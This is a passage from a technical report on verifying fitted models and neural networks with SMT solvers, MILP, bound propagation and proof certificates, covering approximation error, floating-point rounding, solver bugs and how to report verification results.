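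A failed run doesn't show that the system is unstable or unsafe. Fossil stops after 25 rounds, or 100 for requirements that need two functions. With dReal, Fossil can also repeatedly reject a correct function because of false counterexamples. The resting point is especially difficult because V and its rate of change are both zero there, and the margin shrinks to nothing nearby. Fossil therefore leaves out a very small region around that point when it uses dReal to prove stability, but doesn't have to with Z3.

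Edwards and colleagues expect training, but not nonlinear SMT solving, to scale well to more state variables. They suggest other verification methods for larger systems, including specialised tools for networks built from hinge functions.

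## Replacing nonlinear features with piecewise linear functions or bounds

A verifier can avoid nonlinear arithmetic by replacing each nonlinear feature with a piecewise linear function and allowing for the approximation error. This method fixes the pieces and the error bound before the search starts, whereas incremental linearisation adds lines as needed. Many neural network verifiers use a related technique, enclosing each feature between two lines and splitting the region wherever the enclosure is too loose. On some problems with two inputs, one such tool has been 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

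### Straight pieces with a proved error

A piecewise linear function can approximate a feature of one variable by joining points on its curve with straight lines. On a piece of width w, the line differs from the curve by at most M·w²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. For x², M is 2, so k equal pieces between 0 and 1 give an error of 1/(4k²). M is at most ω² for sin(ωx) and at most 2/h² for a Gaussian bump of width h, so fast oscillations and narrow bumps need more pieces for the same accuracy.

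If feature k has weight wk and its piecewise linear replacement has error at most ek, the replacement model differs from the original by at most Σ|wk|·ek. The verifier finds the minimum of the replacement model and subtracts this bound. If the result meets the requirement, so does the original model. Otherwise, the verifier evaluates the original model at the input that gave the minimum. This either confirms a violation or shows that the approximation needs more pieces.

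In the small example, two equal pieces turn x² into

0.5x + max(x − 0.5, 0).

To minimise an expression with such hinges, the verifier can use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. It writes t for the hinge and adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

t ≥ 0, t ≥ x − 0.5, t ≤ 0.5·b, t ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5·(1 − b).

These constraints force t = 0 and x ≤ 0.5 when b = 0, and t = x − 0.5 and x ≥ 0.5 when b = 1. A MILP solver usually starts by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program, and tries 0 and 1 separately only if necessary.

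| Equal pieces | Error in x² | Minimum of the replacement | Proved lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.2778 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.25 | 0.2344 |

A lower bound with two pieces is too weak to prove f(x) ≥ 0.2, but three pieces are enough. One piece also works, but only by coincidence. Lowering a chord of x² by its maximum error gives the tangent at the middle of the piece, and with an odd number of pieces, one of these tangents touches x² at x = 0.5, where f has its minimum.

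Without such luck, the proved bound can be below the true minimum by as much as the error. The margin in the small example is 0.05, and at least three pieces are needed to bring the error below that. A margin one hundredth as large requires about ten times as many pieces per feature, regardless of the number of core inputs. The difficulty comes from the many combinations of pieces from different features that the solver may have to try.

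### Products and nested features

A product depends on two variables, but it can be written as a difference of squares:

x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Each square is a function of one variable, either x + y or x − y, so the same method applies. If x and y have ranges of width a and b, it is best to divide x by a and y by b first, then multiply the resulting product by a·b. With k pieces for each square, the error in the product is then at most a·b/(4k²). For k = 1, this bound equals the largest error of the McCormick inequalities. For x2·x3 in the collision box, the bound is about 0.009 with one piece and 0.001 with three. A single line approximates sin(x1) in the same model with an error of about 0.0015, so the sine hardly needs splitting.

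Some features apply one function to the result of another, such as a Gaussian bump in several inputs, which is an exponential of a sum of squares. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the approximation error in such cases. The error after each function is at most that function's own approximation error plus its steepest slope times the error in its input. This rule does not account for errors cancelling out, so the total bound can be much too large for models with many layers.

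### Sharing out the pieces in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is essentially a stack of basis-function models. Each connection has its own function of one variable, learned as a weighted sum of splines or Gaussian bumps. Each unit sums the values it receives and passes the result to the next layer. A large network can contain thousands of different curves, so a piecewise linear approximation requires choosing how many pieces to give each one.

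Schwartz and colleagues solve this in two steps. The first uses a dynamic programming method that Richard Bellman published in 1961. For each curve, the program uses 1,000 points along its range. From each starting point, it tries every possible end for the next piece and combines that piece's error with the best result known for the rest of the curve. One run gives the smallest achievable error for every number of pieces and the cut points that achieve it.

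The other step distributes a fixed total number of pieces over the network. Each curve has a sensitivity, which is a bound on how much an error in that curve can change the output. Choosing the number of pieces for each curve to minimise the total weighted error is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general but easy when the budget is a moderate whole number. For example, suppose a model contains 9·x1² + x2², with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the budget is six pieces. Three pieces for each square give a total weighted error of 0.28, while four for x1² and two for x2² give 0.20.

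In the tests, each network input could vary between −r and r, and the aim was to bound the output as tightly as possible. The baseline gave every curve the same number of pieces but still used dynamic programming to place them. The table shows selected results for r = 0.01 and an average of five pieces per curve.

| What the network computes | Inputs | Width with interval arithmetic | Width with equal numbers of pieces | Width with optimised numbers |
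|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 168 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |
| Spherical harmonic | 2 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Exponential of a sum of squared sines | 100 | 0.260 | 0.259 | 0.235 |
| Knee angle for a prosthesis | 50 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| Product x1·x2 | 2 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |

The optimised allocation gave narrower bounds than the baseline on 10 of 13 networks. On the knee-angle and product networks, it did worse than interval arithmetic, probably because the sensitivities are worst-case estimates. With equal numbers of pieces, the bounds on seven networks were no narrower than those from interval arithmetic.

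All these bounds look loose for such a small region. The product of two numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 varies by only 0.0002, but the narrowest interval for the product network was 0.936 wide. Unless the network learned multiplication very badly, nearly all of that width is approximation error. One likely reason is that the pieces cover each curve's whole range so that later queries can reuse them, which leaves few in the region of interest. Someone verifying only one region could compute pieces just for that region.

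The bounds are also not fully proved, because the program measured each error only at the 1,000 points. Schwartz and colleagues derived a correction for the gaps between the points but left it out of the experiments because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand. For x² between 0 and 1 with five pieces, however, their general formula adds about 0.004 to an error of 0.01. For smooth features with a known second derivative, the M·w²/8 formula needs no such correction.

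The largest network in the study, with 53,200 parameters, predicts voltages and power flows in an electrical grid. Solving its MILPs exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds each for all but the smallest numbers of pieces. The weather network, with about 22,000 parameters, was the largest that the method could handle.

### Global optimisation and polynomial bounds

A global optimiser can keep the curves exact, as Karia, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) do for KANs with spline features in *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*. They give each interval between adjacent knots a binary variable that is 1 if the input lies in that interval and 0 otherwise. A standard recurrence then builds higher-degree splines by multiplying the input by lower-degree ones, so the problem contains products of variables as well as binary variables.

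The solver, SCIP, splits the problem into ever smaller parts. It computes a lower bound for each part from a relaxation, and discards the part if this bound is above the best value found so far. A verifier can stop earlier than an optimiser, as soon as every lower bound meets the requirement or one point violates it. Karia and colleagues found that the computational effort was modest mainly for networks with fewer than five inputs or outputs. The collision task has five varying inputs, so it is just outside that range.

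Polynomial models allow two other kinds of bound. Bernstein bounds rewrite a polynomial as a weighted average of fixed numbers, its Bernstein coefficients, with weights that depend on the input. On a box, the polynomial therefore can't fall below the smallest coefficient. For the small example,

x² − x + 0.5 = 0.5·(1 − x)² + 0·2x(1 − x) + 0.5·x².

The three weights, (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x², are never negative between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1, so f(x) is never below the smallest coefficient. The coefficients are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which proves only that f(x) ≥ 0. Splitting the interval at x = 0.5 gives coefficients of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the left and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 on the right, which proves that f(x) ≥ 0.25. The drawback is the number of coefficients, which is 4⁵ = 1,024 per box for five inputs that each appear up to the third power.

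Sum-of-squares methods try to write the polynomial in a form that is obviously nonnegative. In the small example, f(x) − 0.2 = (x − 0.5)² + 0.05, which proves the requirement for every x. If the requirement only has to hold inside a box, the proof may also multiply squares by expressions such as x·(1 − x), which are nonnegative only inside the box. Semidefinite programming can search for such proofs. With five inputs, the main unknown is a 21 × 21 matrix for degree four and a 56 × 56 matrix for degree six. A failed search doesn't prove that a counterexample exists, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The method also requires polynomials, so it doesn't apply directly to sines or Gaussian bumps.

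### Propagating linear bounds

Bound propagation uses the same tangents and chords as a linear relaxation but needs no linear programming solver. It encloses each feature between two lines. To bound the weighted sum from below, it replaces each feature that has a positive weight with its lower line and each feature that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function below the model, and its minimum over a box is at the corner given by the signs of its slopes.

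The choice of line strongly affects the bound. In the small example, the tangent to x² at 0.5 gives the true minimum, 0.25, but the tangents at 0 and 1 both give −0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN can adjust the lines by gradient descent to improve the final bound.

When an input appears more than once in an expression, linear bounds can give a tighter range than interval arithmetic. In the collision box, interval arithmetic gave a far too wide range for x1 − sin(x1). Replacing sin(x1) with its bounds 0.986·x1 and x1 puts the expression between 0 and 0.014·x1. The resulting range over the box is 0 to 0.0039, which is exact to the digits shown.

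If the bound is too weak, the verifier splits the box and tries again. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to choose which input to split. The simpler way is to split the input with the widest range. They usually prefer to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of the linear bound's slope in that input, then split the input with the largest product. One bounding pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before computing any bounds, alpha-beta-CROWN normally looks for a counterexample by running gradient descent from many starting points.

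*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a part of α,β-CROWN that can also split the range of an intermediate value, such as the argument of one sine. This tightens the upper and lower lines around that sine without dividing every core input. GenBaB reuses linear bounds from the first pass to estimate how much each possible split would help. It takes the cutting point from a precomputed table of points that minimise the area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the cut. For sine features, computing this table took 112 seconds, once per model.

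Shi and colleagues tested whether an image classifier gives the same output when every colour value changes by up to 1/255. They removed the images that plain bound propagation could verify and those for which they found a counterexample. The table shows how many of the remaining 100 images each method verified within 300 seconds.

| Function in the network | Layers × units | No splitting | Older rule for splitting | GenBaB |
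|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine | 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Logistic | 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| GeLU (a smoothed hinge) | 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Choosing better values to split raised the number from 9 to 56 for the smaller sine network, and the table of cutting points added 4 more.

These networks have thousands of inputs, but each input varies only slightly, so a few lines can describe the network well. A basis-function model with five inputs that vary over much of their range could be harder. The power-grid benchmark in the same study may be a closer comparison. A network outputs settings for the power plants, and the verifier checks them against physical equations containing sines, squares and products. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 cases, and gradient descent found a counterexample to the other. Without splitting,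 the tool proved only 16.

### Speed compared with dReal

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison with an SMT solver in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They trained neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions and gave the stability conditions to both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
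|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking, larger control limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
| Path tracking, smaller control limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s | 406 |
| Pendulum, smaller torque limit | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s | 434 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s | 9,966 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s | – |

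Part of the speed-up probably comes from hardware, since α,β-CROWN can use a GPU. The researchers also develop α,β-CROWN and had added tighter bounds for the derivatives in these conditions. Even so, a factor of several hundred is hard to explain by tuning alone. Bak and colleagues' refined interval method had a similar advantage over dReal on one query.

Even with the speed-up, verification time still grows with the number of inputs. It rose from about 4 seconds with two state variables to 21 hours with four. For a drone model with six state variables, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to prove only that the system never leaves a certain region once inside it. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many products in the conditions, which linear bounds enclose poorly. A later extension uses the linear bounds to cut away parts of a box that can't contain a violation. According to *The 6th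 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it reduced the running time on Lyapunov problems by more than half.

A collision model with a few features is a much simpler formula than the Lyapunov condition for the pole on a cart, so these times don't directly indicate how long verifying it would take. Testing such a model would take little work, because α,β-CROWN supports products, powers, sines and exponentials and has an interface that accepts dReal's Python commands. Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial that users with an existing dReal script only have to change the line that imports the solver.

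### Features that are piecewise linear from the start

Approximation errors disappear if the model uses piecewise linear features in the first place. With the features x and max(x − 0.5, 0), least squares fits the three data points of the small example exactly, just as it did with x and x²:

g(x) = 0.5 − 0.5x + max(x − 0.5, 0).

This model has its minimum at the knot, where g(0.5) = 0.25, so checking three points proves g(x) ≥ 0.2. The formula for g is the same as the earlier two-piece replacement, but here g is the model itself, so there is no error to subtract. Between the data points, g and f differ by up to 0.0625, and we can't tell from the three data points which is closer to the truth.

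ReLU networks, which are neural networks built from hinges, extend this idea by learning where to put the knots. Verifying them exactly is still NP-complete, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, and Shi and colleagues give this as the reason to use relaxed bounds. But ReLU networks can be much easier to verify than smooth ones, as MathSAT's results in the electric motor tests showed.

Decision trees use only steps. The boosted-tree model in Kumar's earthquake study adds up the outputs of 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. Each tree becomes a nested "if–then–else" expression with a constant at every leaf, so the SMT solver needs only linear arithmetic. The solver found each of the four counterexamples within a second. The explainable boosting machine needed roughly 26,000 such conditions, mostly for steps that depend on two inputs, and the solver took 22 minutes to find the counterexample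 to the distance requirement for this model.

Some requirements on additive models can also be proved by checking each term separately. One of Kumar's requirements was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. Checking this directly means comparing two copies of the model, which took 480 seconds for a boosted-tree model trained to satisfy it. But if no single tree lowers the risk as shaking increases, neither does their sum, and checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds. The same method works for any weighted sum of features, including smooth ones. It can't disprove a requirement, because an increase in one term may offset a decrease in another.

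The large loss of accuracy in the study came from forcing the models to follow physical trends, such as higher risk with stronger shaking. These constraints lowered the accuracy of the boosted trees from 82.5% to 69.3%, about the same loss as for the boosting machine. None of the 33 variants both exceeded 80% accuracy and passed a sampled test of the shaking requirement. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from patterns that were useful on this dataset but physically wrong.

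This study had no smooth model for comparison, so its results can't show what is lost by choosing trees over smooth features. An engineer can measure that loss by fitting both kinds of model to the same data before deciding which one to verify.

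## What a solver's answer guarantees

For an "unsat" answer to show that a running system is safe, the deployed program must compute nearly what the formula describes, the solver must have made no error, and the model must predict the real system well enough.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A deployed model rounds after almost every operation, while most SMT queries describe exact arithmetic. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) ran into this mismatch when they tried to prove that a simulated car, steered by a neural network, never strays too far from its path. They simulated the car in MATLAB, used linear programming to fit a function to the results, and had dReal check that this function forms a barrier that the car can't cross. But MATLAB and dReal may compute the network's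 exponentials slightly differently, and may read its weights differently.

Tuncali and colleagues sidestepped the problem in two ways. They used MATLAB only to suggest candidates, which is harmless because dReal checks each one. They also assumed that the deployed controller uses exactly the functions and weights in the dReal query, which no ordinary floating-point program does. The query required dReal to show that the function decreases at a rate of more than 10⁻⁶, so the proof still holds under any mismatch that changes this rate by less than that. They didn't calculate whether the real mismatch is that small.

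The small example shows how rounding can break a proved requirement. The bound f(x) ≥ 0.25 holds for all real x, but in double precision, the usual 64-bit format, whether it holds depends on the order of operations. Computing (x² − x) + 0.5 never gives less than 0.25, but computing (x² + 0.5) − x gives 0.25 − 2⁻⁵⁴ at x = 0.5 − 3·2⁻⁵⁴. This happens because x² + 0.5 falls halfway between two representable numbers and the processor rounds it down.

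A slightly stricter requirement allows for rounding error. Except when the result is extremely small, each double-precision operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The three operations in (x² + 0.5) − x give results of at most 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so the total error is at most about 3u. If the solver proves f(x) ≥ t + 10⁻¹⁵ over the real numbers, the computed output is at least t.

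For a model with K features, the error is at most about

(K + 1)·u·(|w0| + Σ|wk·φk(x)|) + Σ|wk|·ek,

where ek is the error in computing feature k. The engineer adds the largest value of this expression over the region to the required minimum. It is usually tiny, but large weights that cancel each other can make it matter. Suppose x1 and sin(x1) have weights of 10⁶ and −10⁶ in the collision box. In double precision, the first part of the bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In single precision, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, it is 0.1.

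Several tools calculate such bounds. Gappa combines interval arithmetic with error analysis and produces a certificate for Coq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after a small trusted core has checked every step. Fluctuat tracks the real value, the computed value and the sources of error through a whole program, including its loops (*FloatLib*, 2026). *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that the aircraft industry uses Fluctuat on the numerical libraries of control programs. Astrée, another analyser for aircraft software, mostly uses a general bound on rounding error instead of tracking each bit (*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*). For a sine or an exponential, the engineer also needs an error bound for the library function that the deployed program calls.

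The collision task fixes x4 at exactly 0.58023977559, but no binary floating-point number has this value, so a proof for that value alone covers no input the program can receive. Replacing the value with a very narrow interval fixes the problem. The query should also use the exact weights stored in the program, not rounded decimals from a printout.

Even a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program, since a compiler may reorder operations. Urban and Miné note that under the aviation standard DO-178C, source-level verification counts for the compiled program only if the compilation process is also certified.

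### Bugs in nonlinear solvers

A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the model on it. A false "unsat" looks just like a correct one.

*Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) describes one possible cause, which the developers of dReal found in a standard C library. Interval solvers round upper bounds upwards, and in this rounding mode the library returned more than 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592) instead of about −0.65. The library came with Ubuntu 12.10, and the error could affect any constraint solver that used it.

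Fuzz testing looks for such faults by running solvers on huge numbers of generated formulas. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) presents OpFuzz, which replaces an operator in an existing formula, such as < with >, and compares the answers of two solvers. In a year of testing, it found 819 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, including 184 soundness bugs, in which the two solvers gave opposite answers. The table shows the bugs in nonlinear real arithmetic.

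| Solver and type of formula | Soundness bugs | Invalid solutions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, without quantifiers | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| Z3, with quantifiers | 20 | – | 44 |
| CVC4, without quantifiers | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| CVC4, with quantifiers | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Nonlinear real arithmetic accounted for 32 of Z3's 157 soundness bugs and 4 of CVC4's 27. Counterexample queries have no quantifiers, so the most relevant figures are the 12 bugs in Z3 and 3 in CVC4 that involved quantifier-free formulas. Some of these bugs may have produced a false "sat" rather than a false "unsat". The counts also reflect testing effort, since OpFuzz ran longer on types of formula with more examples to start from. The developers had fixed 685 of the 819 bugs OpFuzz found by the time the paper appeared.

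Other fuzzers have found more bugs. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reported 29 critical bugs in seven solvers. *Once4All* (2025) generated about ten million formulas and led to 45 bug reports for Z3 and cvc5, including 4 soundness bugs and 6 invalid solutions. Most of the confirmed bugs affected only development versions, which is a reason to use a released version for verification, but three bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. *Once4All* doesn't count nonlinear bugs separately, so it is hard to tell whether the solvers' nonlinear reasoning has become more reliable.

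An easy safeguard against solver bugs is to run a second solver that uses a different method. If Yices proves a polynomial query with algebra and MathSAT proves it with linear lemmas, a single bug is unlikely to explain both answers.

### Proofs that another program can check

A stronger safeguard is a certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a simpler program can check. For the small example, it can be very short. The tangent rule at 0.5 gives z ≥ x − 0.25, and the negated requirement gives z < x − 0.3. The checker only has to confirm that the tangent rule is valid and that the two inequalities can't both hold, regardless of how the solver found the tangent.

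Coverage is best for incremental linearisation. cvc5's *Enum ProofRule* lists rules for the signs of products, tangent planes, and bounds on sine, the exponential and π. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) translated cvc5's proofs into Lean, another proof assistant. It supported about 200 of cvc5's 662 rules and left the user to prove any step it couldn't translate. *Formalization of a Proof Calculus for Incremental Linearization* (Mascarenhas, Khan and colleagues, 2026) then proved in Lean that cvc5's linearisation rules, including those for transcendental functions, are valid, and extended Lean-SMT to check proofs that use them.

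Algebraic proofs are harder to check because each excluded cell depends on a theorem about where polynomials can change sign. In *Proving UNSAT in QF NRA*, Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues wrote that even their proposed steps would leave them some way short of a fully verified checker. The rule list for cvc5 1.1.2 included rules for algebraic coverings, but the current list has none. Linearisation is therefore the better first choice for an engineer who needs a checkable proof of a polynomial query.

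*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an extended version of Z3 that writes certificates, along with two formally verified checkers. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. The checkers and a separate method for bit-level queries certified all 3,726 test queries. However, these queries came from Verus, a program verification tool, and the checkers accept only the kind of formula that Verus produces. Their nonlinear reasoning consists mainly of a sign rule for products. The success rate is therefore weak evidence that this approach could certify results about fitted models.

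dReal's proofs have a different form. Gao, Kong and Clarke turn each pruning step into a claim that a certain box contains no solution. A separate checker tests the claim with simple interval arithmetic and, if that is too imprecise, splits the box and asks dReal for a more detailed proof. They tried this on 916 inequalities from the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes per problem, dReal answered "unsat" for 107, and the checker validated 72 of those proofs. Checking can take much longer than solving: one problem with six variables took 1.7 seconds to solve and 204 seconds to check.

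Proof checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found soundness defects in three of them and in five solvers, including Z3. A proof assistant's small core, which many people use and examine, is therefore a better final check than an ordinary program.

### The fitted model and the real system

Urban and Miné point out that when a method checks a model, its guarantees hold only for that model, not for the original system. Even a perfect proof about the model therefore doesn't show that the real vehicles stay apart. The proof by Tuncali and colleagues, for instance, applies to a car that moves at constant speed and turns exactly as its controller commands.

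With a bound on the model's error, a proof about the model can also guarantee the true distance. Let d(x) be the true minimum distance between the vehicles, and suppose that |f(x) − d(x)| ≤ E for every x in the box. Then proving f(x) ≥ c + E guarantees d(x) ≥ c. The small example's margin of 0.05 allows for a model error of up to 0.05.

E is hard to find. The largest error on a test set isn't enough, because the error may be larger between the test points. A limit on how fast the true quantity can change, perhaps from physics, helps by bounding that quantity between measurements. Suppose the three data points of the small example are exact, and the true curve has a slope of at most 1 in either direction. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, the curve could still fall from 0.25 to 0.125 before rising to 0.5. The real system could therefore violate the requirement f(x) ≥ 0.2, although the fitted model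 provably meets it. Eleven exact measurements at 0, 0.1, …, 1 that agree with f would rule this out, because the true curve could then fall no lower than 0.205. With five inputs, a grid with eleven values per input would need 161,051 measurements.

Outside the training data, the error can grow very quickly, especially for polynomials of high degree. Suppose the true relationship and the fitted model are both polynomials of degree d, and differ by at most 0.01 for inputs between −1 and 1. At x = 1.2, a tenth of the range's width beyond its edge, they can differ by about 0.02 if d = 2, 0.06 if d = 4, and 2.5 if d = 10. These figures are 0.01 times the values of the Chebyshev polynomials, which grow faster outside the interval than any other polynomials of the same degree and with the same bounds inside it. Sines and Gaussian bumps can't grow like this, but they can be just as wrong. For example,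 a Gaussian model predicts roughly w0 far from all its centres, whatever the real system does.

A verification region can include areas with little or no training data without anyone noticing. The 2017 collision study had 3,000 training cases. Even if all of them lay in the verification box, dividing the range of each of the five varying inputs into five parts would give 3,125 cells, so at least 125 would contain no data. Before relying on a proof, an engineer should check how much of the region the data cover, and collect more data or shrink the region where they are sparse. SMLP similarly collects more data by sampling the real system again around a proposed setting.

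### Reporting unknown answers and timeouts

"Unknown" means the solver stopped without deciding the query, perhaps because its method can't handle the formula or because it reached an internal limit. A timeout means the user's time limit ran out first. Neither is evidence for or against the requirement. For example, dReal failed to prove 809 of the 916 inequalities in the tests by Gao, Kong and Clarke, although most are presumably true because they are lemmas in the proof of a theorem.

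A verification study should therefore keep these outcomes apart:

| Outcome | What it establishes about the formula |
|---|---|
| "unsat", with a checked proof | The requirement holds |
| "unsat", without a checked proof | The requirement holds if the solver is correct |
| "sat" or "δ-sat", confirmed by evaluating the model | The requirement fails |
| "δ-sat", not confirmed | Nothing yet |
| "unknown", timeout, out of memory or crash | Nothing |

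The study should also give the solver's version and options, the time limit, the hardware, the value of δ, and the margins for rounding and model error. Urban and Miné write that if a tool is sound only for idealised real numbers, this limitation must be stated explicitly.

Running times should be reported with the number of unsolved queries. For example, MathSAT's average of about six minutes on the smooth electric motor networks covers only 7 of the 60 queries.

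If a solver verifies only part of a region, the report should list the boxes it could not verify. Suppose it verifies 1,000 of 1,024 equal boxes in the collision task and times out on the other 24. Those 24 make up 2.3% of the volume, but the vehicles may spend far more of their time there. The engineer can split those boxes, or have the vehicle brake whenever its inputs fall inside one of them, if braking is safe there.
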